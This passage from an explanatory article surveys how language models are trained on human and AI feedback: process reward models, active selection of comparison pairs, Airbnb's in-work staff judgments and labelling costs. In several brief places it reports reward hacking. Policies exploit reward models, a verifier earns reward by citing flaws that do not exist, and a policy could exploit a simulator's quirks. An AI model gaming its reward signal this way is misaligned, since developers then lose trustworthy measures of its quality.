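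They also adapted OpenAI's selection rule. Their search favours attempts that reach a wrong answer from a point where the model usually succeeds, since these probably contain an avoidable mistake. The method produced 1.5 million labels. Using the resulting reward model to weight a vote among many solutions raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%.

Monte Carlo estimation measures whether a model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A weak model may fail to finish from a good step, and a strong one may notice the mistake about the $4 and recover. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), labels have become noisier with newer models that check and correct their own work. The same study used about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics chips to label nearly a million steps this way. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive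 Mutual Information* (2026) instead measures how much each step shifts a model's probabilities towards the right answer and away from a wrong one, which cuts the time and computing by more than 80%.

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of labels by training reward models from the same starting model. The F1 score in the table, out of 100, combines how often a reward model locates the first error in a flawed solution with how often it marks a correct solution as error-free.

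| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was clearly the best of the three at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at choosing among eight answers. None of the three beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a best-of-8 test counts only the final answer. A reward model therefore loses nothing by missing bad reasoning behind a right answer, and may lose a point if it detects that reasoning and picks a different solution.

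Human labels also lost their lead at finding errors. The researchers kept only solutions where Monte Carlo estimation and the AI judge agreed on the location of the error. On the 860,000 examples, this removed about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked as well as training on the judge's labels alone. A reward model of the same size, trained on a larger dataset filtered the same way, scored 73.5 without any human step labels.

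### What human step labels are for in 2025 and 2026

Developers now need far fewer human labels to train a step-level reward model. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues had a language model write detailed checks of existing solutions. They kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched PRM800K's human labels on every step, about 8,000 labels in total. A model fine-tuned on these checks was better at finding errors than a standard reward model trained on all 712,000 labels in their copy of the dataset.

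In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without human labels or answer keys. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measured the probability a language model assigned to those signs. The reward model then learned to place the first minus sign where it was most probable. In a best-of-8 test, this model averaged 60.1%, and an otherwise identical one trained on PRM800K's labels averaged 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that their model may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors.

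Retraining the answering model (the policy) on step scores, which OpenAI left out of its 2023 study, has proved harder than using the scores to choose among answers. DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing R1 but dropped them from its large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, automatic labels may be poor while human ones don't scale, and the policy learns to exploit the reward model. In tests by Gadetsky and colleagues, training one policy with the PRM800K-based reward model collapsed within 50 updates. The reward model made without human labels trained the same policy successfully, but another policy eventually exploited both reward models.

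In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek started with human judgments of proofs and then automated the judging. Experts scored whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trained a verifier to predict those scores. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing flaws that didn't exist, so experts also graded its criticisms, and DeepSeek used those grades to train a second checker. DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model by reinforcement learning on the verifier's scores.

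A proof usually has no final answer to check, so the developers couldn't search for convincing wrong answers as OpenAI had. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the second checker to confirm any flaws it reported. This process replaced human labelling completely in the last two rounds of training, and the developers found that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computing per problem.

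People still label steps to check the automatic methods. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes a reward model for agents that analyse data. Language models label the steps, and human experts verify a portion before the developers label the rest. Researchers also pay people to mark the solutions used to test reward models. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, each item took an annotator about ten minutes and cost $2.

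## Selecting which answers reviewers compare

Unlike a mathematics problem, a cover letter has no answer key, so a developer usually has the agent write two and asks a reviewer to compare them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had the agent write sixteen answers and used an ensemble to pick the two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their policy did as well as a conventionally trained one did with 200,000. However, a program made the comparisons instead of human reviewers, and only part of the reduction in comparisons came from how the pairs were picked.

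### Four training schedules

The Google DeepMind researchers compared four methods. All four start from the same fine-tuned version of Gemma, a language model with 9 billion weights, and get one comparison per prompt.

| Method | When the reward model and policy change | Which model writes the answers | Which pair the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | once, after all the comparisons | the starting model | a random pair |
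| Periodic RLHF | every 25,600 comparisons, from scratch | the latest finished policy | a random pair |
| Online RLHF | slightly, after every 64 comparisons | the current policy | a random pair out of sixteen answers |
| Online RLHF with selection | slightly, after every 64 comparisons | the current policy | the pair out of sixteen on which the ensemble disagrees most |

In offline training, the comparisons cover only what the agent did at the start, which led to endless rallies in Pong. Periodic training reduces this problem, and shorter periods work better, but every period requires training both networks again. Online training makes small adjustments instead.

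In all four methods, the policy learns from pairs of answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B. Training then raises A's probability and lowers B's, each with a strength of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In plain online training, the policy learns from the two answers the reviewer compared and from the answers with the highest and lowest reward-model scores among the sixteen. The version with selection trains similarly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights, whereas InstructGPT's penalty kept its policy close to the fixed SFT model.

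Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. A developer can go back to a version from before the collapse or make smaller updates to delay it, but Asghari and colleagues found that both reduced performance. They instead added a small positive number, the *affirmative nudge*, to every training signal. With a made-up nudge of 0.02, the signals in the example become +0.22 for A and −0.18 for B.

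Without the nudge, the two signals cancel out, so training pushes B down exactly as hard as it pushes A up. Pushing an answer down doesn't determine what the policy writes instead, which may be worse. The nudge probably helps because it makes each pair also pull the policy slightly towards text it already writes.

### One hundred heads on one reward model

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 variance rule used three separate reward models, which would take a lot of computation if each had 9 billion weights. The models in Asghari and colleagues' ensemble share one large network, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers. A small network on top, called a *head*, turns those numbers into a score. One main head scores answers for training the policy, and 100 more heads measure uncertainty. Together, the extra heads add well under 5% to the number of weights.

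Heads that share a network and learn from the same comparisons could all make the same predictions. To prevent this, each of the 100 heads adds the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that learns. Where there are plenty of comparisons, the learning network can compensate for the random one, so the heads' predictions become similar. On unfamiliar answers, the random networks still make the predictions differ.

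The system selects a comparison as follows:

1. The current policy writes sixteen answers to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of the 100 heads scores the answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a predicted chance that one answer beats the other.
3. The system calculates the variance of the 100 predictions for each pair.
4. The pair with the highest variance goes to the reviewer.
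5. After 64 prompts, the shared network and main head train on the new choices. The 100 heads then train on the same choices while the shared network stays fixed.

If half the heads give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all the heads give it 50%, or all give it 90%, the variance is 0.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and berries as positive or negative, without giving reasons. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A reviewer's choice between these would give almost no information about what makes a good answer. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a choice between those shows which reading of the comment is right.

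### How much of the gain came from selection?

The tenfold saving is for the full method relative to offline training, and besides selecting answers, the full method updates the policy continuously and uses the nudge. The effect of selection is the difference between the two online methods. They also use different heads, but Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex head didn't help the methods without selection.

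According to a review of the paper in The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, periodic and plain online training improved on offline training but fell short of the version with selection. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains. They plot the win rates as curves but don't state how much of the tenfold saving comes from each change. They report that earlier research on selecting comparisons found savings of two to five times, with a narrower range of prompts.

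The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, as DPO does. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but clearly worse than online training with a reward model.

### A simulated reviewer and a projected 1,000-fold gain

A simulator, not people, made all of these choices. It is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma, and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores both answers, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate each answer's probability of winning, and picks the winner at random according to those probabilities. The reward model being trained assumes the same formula, so the simulated choices fit its assumptions better than people's choices would. The simulator also applies the same preferences throughout, whereas different reviewers may prefer different things.

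The same simulator also judged the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts. If a policy learned to exploit one of the simulator's quirks, its win rate would go up.

Asghari and colleagues project that their method would need a million choices to match offline training on a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. They fitted each method's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)⁻ᵇ,

where n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Small differences in b have large effects. If b is twice as large for one method, the other needs 100 times as much data to match each tenfold increase. That is roughly how a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices grows to 1,000-fold at a million. But the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data.

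### Near ties, large gaps or disagreement

Other researchers recommend asking reviewers to compare different pairs. The made-up example below lists four pairs of answers, each with an estimated score gap and a plausible range for the true gap. Each of four selection rules picks a different pair.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible gaps | Chance that the first answer wins | Rule that picks the pair |
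|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 45% to 60% | smallest estimated gap |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 33% to 79% | least certain winner |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 38% to 97% | widest range of predictions |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 97% to 99% | largest plausible gap |

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that selects pair 2. They want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair correctly, so they ask only about pairs whose plausible range includes zero. A pair's score is half the width of its range minus the size of the estimated gap. Pair 2 scores 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, pair 3 scores 0.5 and pair 1 scores 0.2. Pair 4 scores −3.5 because its winner is already clear. The rule favours near ties only when the reward model also has little information about them.

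Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small true gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Always picking the pair with the widest range spreads the labels almost evenly and takes roughly d/ε² labels to identify every winner. Zhao and Jun's rule stops selecting the easy pairs early and needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

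They also tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chat replies. They trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the rule's selections predicted held-out choices better than those trained using five alternatives, including random selection. The rule's reward models also picked better replies from sets of eight, as scored by two other reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

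Pure near-tie selection, which would pick pair 1, did worse. On the Anthropic data, it lagged at first but later reached a similar accuracy. In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, it finished far behind every other method. It kept selecting the hard pairs, which were all alike in one respect, and learned too little about the rest.

Finding out which answer wins a near tie may not be worth the labels. If reviewers prefer one answer 51% of the time, it takes nearly 10,000 judgments of that pair alone to be 95% confident which answer they prefer, and an agent that gives the other answer does only slightly worse by their preferences. Zhao and Jun leave open how their reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it.

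Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, argue for pairs like pair 4, because when one answer is much better than the other, the judge is less likely to make a mistake and the policy gets a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. They test two rules for choosing such pairs. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random plausible score for every answer, then pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

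For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote the candidate answers, and an AI judge compared the selected pair. The researchers then trained a policy with DPO on the comparisons. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons from the large-gap rules did better on average across four tests than policies trained on 60,000 random ones. This is the basis for the paper's claim of matching or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The large-gap rules reduce the number of judgments needed, but each prompt still needs 30 answers, which take a lot of computing to generate.

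Asghari and colleagues' variance rule would favour pair 3, where either choice would contradict many of the heads' predictions. The rule works only if disagreement is a good measure of what the reward model has yet to learn. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several ways of estimating uncertainty while training reward models. Selecting pairs with an ensemble clearly beat random selection, but selecting them with dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it, did not.

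The rules can also be combined. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, start with an answer that looks best and use a two-part formula to choose a rival for it. One part favours rivals that are also strong, and the other favours rivals for which the predicted winner varies most. In 38 runs on a standard numerical optimisation problem, weighting the two parts equally required the fewest comparisons. That test didn't involve a language model.

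### An accurate reward model or a better policy

The researchers may disagree because Zhao and Jun want an accurate reward model, while Melikidze and colleagues mainly want a better policy. Melikidze and colleagues trained both a reward model and a policy on the same comparisons, so their results can test this explanation. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. Melikidze and colleagues consider differences significant if they are at least 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models.

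| Selection rule | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two likely best answers | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS (large gap) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The best way to select answers depends on whether the comparisons will train a reward model or a policy. Selecting the most uncertain comparisons produced a slightly but not significantly better reward model than random selection, and a clearly worse policy. Always pairing answers from a large and a small model of the same family, and treating the large model's answer as better, produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. These pairs need no judge, but they cover too narrow a range of answers to train a good reward model.

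Different goals don't fully explain the results, because the large-gap rules also produced the best reward models in the table. They also don't explain why DeepMind's variance rule improved a policy while the greatest-uncertainty rule here made one worse.

A more convincing explanation for that difference is that the two methods use comparisons differently. DPO trains the policy on the same pair that the judge compared, so an uninformative pair of similar answers is also a poor training example. DeepMind's method first uses the comparison to improve the reward model, then also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers, which have the largest gap in score. DeepMind can therefore ask the judge about uncertain pairs and still train the policy on clear ones.

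The two uncertainty rules also measure different things. Melikidze and colleagues estimate a range for each answer's score separately. If some heads score every answer to a prompt 1 point higher than other heads do, the ranges widen even though all the heads predict the same winners. The variance rule uses predicted choices, so these differences don't affect it.

Thompson sampling gave similarly mixed results. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) got their best results with *double Thompson sampling*, which compares two answers that each look best under a different random draw of plausible scores. They trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, the same rule ("two likely best answers" in the table) did worse than random selection for both the policy and the reward model. It found good answers,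 but the two answers in each pair were often too close in quality to be useful for training.

Large gaps don't always help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested online DPO on models with up to 7 billion weights. Its selection method kept the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. This didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The main benefit was more stable training. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to be harmless, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and with two of the judges, scores on standard ability tests fell by about 10 to 12 points on average. With selection, scores barely fell. The study tested only one selection method, so it doesn't rule out gains from the others.

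Differences in the candidate answers may explain why large gaps helped in one study but not the other. Answers from 30 different models vary more widely in quality than answers from one policy, so a selection rule can find a clear contrast that a random pair would often miss.

The two studies also measured the gap differently. One used DPO's implicit reward, which *Less is More* (2025) found only weakly related to the scores of a separate reward model. In some pairs, one answer scored much higher on the implicit reward and the other scored much higher on the reward model. *Less is More* therefore gives low priority to any pair with a small gap on either measure.

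In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead favour pairs where the reward model scores one answer much higher than the other, but the policy's implicit reward doesn't yet reflect that gap. A policy that already strongly favours the better answer has little to learn from the pair. Across several starting models and training methods, selecting pairs this way produced better policies than using either the reward model's gap or the implicit reward's gap alone. Both studies mainly filter pairs that already have labels, which makes training more effective but doesn't save reviewers any work.

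### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide who judges a pair. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a small, fast model for most comparisons and send the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate but much slower, because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

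The small model has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 6,800 human comparisons. It takes in both answers at once, predicts which one people would prefer, and estimates how far the pair is from anything in its training data. If that distance is above a set threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. The small model still judges close calls that resemble its training data, because a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people are split.

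Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known preferred answers.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

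Uncertain pairs took the judge longer on average, but the method still saved time. Sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs took 245 seconds and was about as accurate as sending a random 42.5%, which took 541 seconds. On RM-Bench, a harder test that includes well-written wrong answers, sending the most uncertain 44% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for random pairs. DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 88.1%.

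The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used these judgments to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% when the small model alone judged the pairs. The rate was 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random pairs. On another test, MT-Bench, one of the policies trained with random selection tied for the best score.

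DeepSeek-R1's verdicts affected only the policy. The small model wasn't trained on them, so it would send similar pairs to the judge again. Xu and colleagues suggest training the small model on those verdicts, which would make the system a full active-learning loop. Another option they suggest is sending the most uncertain pairs to human reviewers instead.

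## Airbnb's support assistant: judgments collected during work

AI judges and simulators made most of the comparisons in the experiments on selecting answers, but some companies already employ people who could judge an agent's work as they use it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which support staff judged an assistant's suggested replies while serving customers. The staff also judged the documents behind each suggestion, so Airbnb could train three parts of the assistant.

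### One case, four judgments

In one of Airbnb's examples, a guest complains about a charge for a reservation that the host hasn't accepted yet. The assistant handles such a message in three stages. A *retrieval* model searches about 10,000 documents, including help articles, internal policies and past cases, and picks 75. A *ranking* model narrows these to eight. A language model, called the *generation* model, then uses those eight to write suggested replies.

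The staff member sees two suggestions in random order and gives four judgments.

| Judgment | What the staff member records | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | which suggestion is better, and by how much | generation |
| Use | whether they would use the suggestion, and why | generation |
| Relevance | how relevant the retrieved documents were | retrieval and ranking |
| Missing knowledge | information they needed that the assistant hadn't found | retrieval and ranking |

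For the guest's question, the staff member selects the reservation's status, "pending", and an internal rule that hosts have 24 hours to respond. The reply explains that Airbnb collects the payment only if the host accepts, and otherwise releases the hold on the guest's card. The list of documents also includes a past case with a very similar question. That reservation had failed because of a payment error, so the advice in that case to contact the bank would be wrong here.

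A human expert and an AI model then check the judgments against what the staff member told the customer. The judgments would be inconsistent if, for example, the staff member told the guest about the 24-hour limit but marked that rule irrelevant, preferred one suggestion but sent the other, or quoted a refund amount without recording it as missing knowledge. Airbnb drops judgments that score badly in this review, along with weak preferences.

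### Retraining the three models

The retrieval model turns each text into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and picks the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the message's. In training, it has to pick out a document that staff marked relevant, or information they added, from a group that also contains documents they marked irrelevant and some random ones. The standard form of this loss is

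−ln(exp(s₊) / Σ exp(s)),

where s₊ is the relevant document's similarity to the message, multiplied by a constant, and the sum runs over every document in the group.

Suppose these similarities are 14 for the 24-hour rule, 15 for the failed-payment case and 8 for an unrelated article about pets. The formula gives the rule a probability of 0.27, the failed-payment case 0.73 and the pets article 0.0007, so the loss is 1.31. Training pushes each wrong document away in proportion to its probability, so nearly all of the push falls on the failed-payment case. A plausible document that a staff member has marked "irrelevant" is therefore much more useful for training than another random document.

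The ranking model reads the message and one document together and learns to output the label staff gave that document, "relevant" or "not relevant". Its score for a new document is the probability it gives to "relevant".

Airbnb trains the generation model with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a form of preference fine-tuning introduced in *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024). Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model, but unlike DPO, it also needs no fixed copy of the starting model. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred reply with a penalty that grows as the rejected reply becomes more probable relative to the preferred one. The penalty is useful because fine-tuning on preferred replies alone can make rejected replies more probable too, as Hong and colleagues found with a small model.

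The developers then test the retrained models and put them back into use, and staff judge the new suggestions. If the training has worked, the next guest with a pending reservation gets a suggestion based on the 24-hour rule. Each round of training mixes old and new judgments, which improved the precision of document selection by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones compared with training only on new judgments.

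### How much better than offline judgments?

The pilot involved 40 support staff who answered US customers by message and had hours to reply. They judged more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day. In a typical case, each of the four judgments took one to two minutes, which adds up to roughly an hour a day per person. Some cases took far longer. Zhao and colleagues report that these staff stayed about as productive as those who made no judgments, but they give no figures.

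Before the pilot, Airbnb collected judgments offline. People reviewed logged and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool. Each model update took three months, and the pilot reduced this to weeks.

The table compares the existing system with versions retrained on offline judgments and on judgments from the pilot. The last column shows how much of the pilot's gain the offline judgments achieved.

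| Measure | Existing system | Offline judgments | Pilot judgments | Share of gain achieved offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 (recall) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 49% |
| Share of the top 8 that are relevant (precision) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 70% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 | 60% |
| Citation accuracy | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 | 41% |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 55% |

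The gains of 11.7% in recall, 14.8% in precision and 8.4% in helpfulness are relative to the existing system. Airbnb could have achieved about half of the recall gain and most of the precision gain by retraining on offline judgments. Collecting judgments during work added the rest and made updates faster.

Even that remainder may overstate the pilot's benefit. The test cases were the most recent tenth of the pilot's data, so they probably resembled the pilot's training data more than they resembled the offline data. Zhao and colleagues also don't say how many offline judgments they used, so it's hard to tell whether the difference came from better judgments, more judgments or newer ones.

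Citation accuracy remained low throughout. It is the number of documents that both the model and the staff member cited, divided by the number that at least one of them cited. If each cites four documents and one is the same, the score is 1/7, or 0.14, slightly above the pilot's result.

People who compared replies preferred the retrained system's 60% of the time and the existing system's 33% of the time. Staff also used the retrained system's suggestions 4.5% more often. Neither test included the system trained on offline judgments, so they can't show whether staff would have noticed a difference between that system and the retrained one.

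The pilot's data helped small models most. Training on it raised the helpfulness score of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 0.37 to 0.64, about the same as a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored without that data. The larger model improved only from 0.63 to 0.64.

The pilot was short and covered only English. Zhao and colleagues warn that staff could tire of judging over a longer period. They suggest making most judgments optional and using active learning to request them where the models are uncertain or disagree, which the pilot didn't do.

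Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) reports analysts' estimate that Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of support issues without a human in the latest quarter, up from 33% the quarter before. The estimate covers all of Airbnb's AI support, so the result can't be credited to the pilot. When the AI resolves an issue alone, no staff member judges its suggestions, so staff judgments will increasingly come from the problems the AI couldn't solve.

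### Preferred replies and replies that staff used

Staff can prefer replies that still cite the wrong documents. When Airbnb trained the generation model on all the clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766 but citation accuracy fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Airbnb then kept only the preferences where staff had also adopted the reply. Citation accuracy rose to 0.137, above its original level, but helpfulness fell to 0.718, losing two thirds of its earlier gain.

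Part of that lost gain may reflect only quirks in how the AI judges score replies. The helpfulness score combines two of these judges, one of them trained on human preferences, and each agrees with experts only about 80% of the time. A staff member's decision to use a reply is probably a stricter test than a preference for it, because the reply then goes to a customer.

### When to ask, and what to throw away

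Airbnb measured the quality of judgments by how often they agreed with what staff told customers.

| Judgment | Offline | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 64% | 83% |
| Use | 72% | 78% |
| Relevance | 44% | 92% |

These figures measure consistency, and a staff member who misunderstands a policy can be consistently wrong. The improvement for preferences also seems unreliable, because agreement in a later experiment with the same tool was about 67%, close to the offline figure. Agreement on relevance stayed above 90%, so the case for collecting relevance judgments during work is much stronger.

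That later experiment, on about 2,000 cases, tested whether staff need to record their judgments immediately. Waiting until after the conversation made almost no difference for preference, use and relevance. For missing knowledge, agreement was 76% when staff recorded it at once and 64% when they waited, perhaps because they forgot what they had looked up. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge immediately where there is time, and leaving the other judgments until after the reply. This would make the method more practical for live chat, where customers expect an answer within moments.

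Airbnb also used an AI filter to remove inconsistent examples and those where the reply didn't follow its instructions. It removed 14% of the retrieval and ranking data and 35% of the generation data. Training on the remaining data raised recall from 0.670 to 0.708 and citation accuracy from 0.112 to 0.131, with no significant change in the other measures.

Without the filter, recall, precision and citation accuracy were the same to three decimal places as with offline judgments. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce such similar results by chance, and Zhao and colleagues don't comment on the match. If the numbers are right, the pilot's advantage in finding documents came entirely from filtering. Nobody has tested whether the same filter would have improved the offline data as much.

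The ranking model did best when trained only on judgments that the checks had confirmed, but the retrieval model did best with a mixture of confirmed and disputed ones, so deleting every doubtful judgment isn't always best.

### Tracing a thumbs-down to the faulty component

Airbnb's staff judge the documents and the reply separately. A thumbs-down alone doesn't identify the faulty component, so developers have to find it themselves. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA found such faults in NVInfo, an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees.

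NVInfo's first component, the router, sends each question to one of seven specialised modules. Another component rephrases the question as search queries. Over three months, employees gave 495 thumbs-down ratings, and the developers looked through the system's records to find the causes:

- **Routing** caused 26 of the failures. For example, the router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the module for public holidays instead of the one for company policies.
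- **Rephrasing** caused an estimated 16, based on a manual review of 250 ratings. In one, the system expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services".
- **Other causes** accounted for the remaining 91.5%, including failures to find the right document and poorly written answers.

The developers used an AI judge to find more routing mistakes. It flagged 140 decisions, but only 32 were wrong. The developers added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and used 60% of the result to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights. On the remaining 40%, the model chose the right module 96% of the time, compared with 14% before fine-tuning. The 70-billion-weight model it replaced had also scored 96%, but the new model took 0.08 seconds per question instead of 0.26.

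For rephrasing, the developers had only ten corrected examples. They gave four of them to a larger language model, which wrote 5,000 more. Fine-tuning on these raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5% and again made the component faster. But the test questions came from the same synthetic set, so the gain on employees' real questions could differ.

With NVIDIA's method, the people who use the assistant do much less work, but the developers do more. Shukla and colleagues say that reviewing the 250 ratings by hand took too long to be practical on a larger scale. Employees also gave little feedback, with only 1,224 ratings in three months, including thumbs-up. At the assistant's usual volume of about 2,000 questions a week, that is roughly one rating for every 20 questions.

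### Storing written comments instead of retraining

A developer can also leave the models' weights unchanged and store reviewers' written comments, which the agent looks up when a relevant case arrives. In an example from Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, an expert comments that an answer should work in PostgreSQL, a database system, and the agent applies this to later database questions. With up to 32 comments, the agent's score for following the experts' expectations on new questions rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and its score for complete answers rose by 12 percentage points. AI judges gave these scores, and Databricks wrote the comments from the same expectations that the judges checked. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a similar method on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. After each failure, the agent saw the correct actions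 and stored a rule for next time. Over four attempts at each task, Mistral Large's success rate was 17.0% with stored rules and 6.4% without them, while Claude Sonnet 5's was 39.7% with them and 24.8% without. The agents repeated the same tasks and the corrections were never wrong, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles new kinds of task or mistaken comments. Both companies were also testing their own products. One advantage of stored rules is that a developer can give them to a different model. Mistral Large's success rate reached 28.9% when it used the rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written.

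## Cost and effect under a fixed budget

Airbnb's support staff spent about an hour a day making judgments as part of their jobs. A developer who hires reviewers has to decide whether to pay them for written answers or comparisons, and whether to give them random or selected cases. The developer could also pay for an AI model to do the work. Three groups of researchers have tested some of these choices by fixing the budget and varying how they spent it.

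The fixed-budget studies used language models with at most 14 billion weights, trained to write chat replies, summaries and short solutions. Nearly all the training was fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by DPO, which trains a model on comparisons without a reward model. None of the budgets included training a reward model, and none of the tests involved an agent doing a long task.

### What one judgment costs

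Simple labels are the cheapest human judgments. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, earned £9 an hour labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. Comparing chat replies can take much longer. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, took between ten seconds and five minutes per comparison.

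*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) takes two more prices for human work from earlier papers and records the price of similar work by GPT-4o. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) calculates computing costs from its own training times.

| What the money buys | Who or what does the work | Price each | Source |
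|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech label | people | $0.083 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Hate-speech label | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Comparison | people | $0.10 to $0.70 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Comparison | people, through Google Cloud | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Written example | people | $0.50 to $1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
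| Judgment for a maths comparison | GPT-4o | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Written maths solution | GPT-4o | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Training on one example | rented graphics chips | $0.00002 to $0.0003 | Wang and colleagues |

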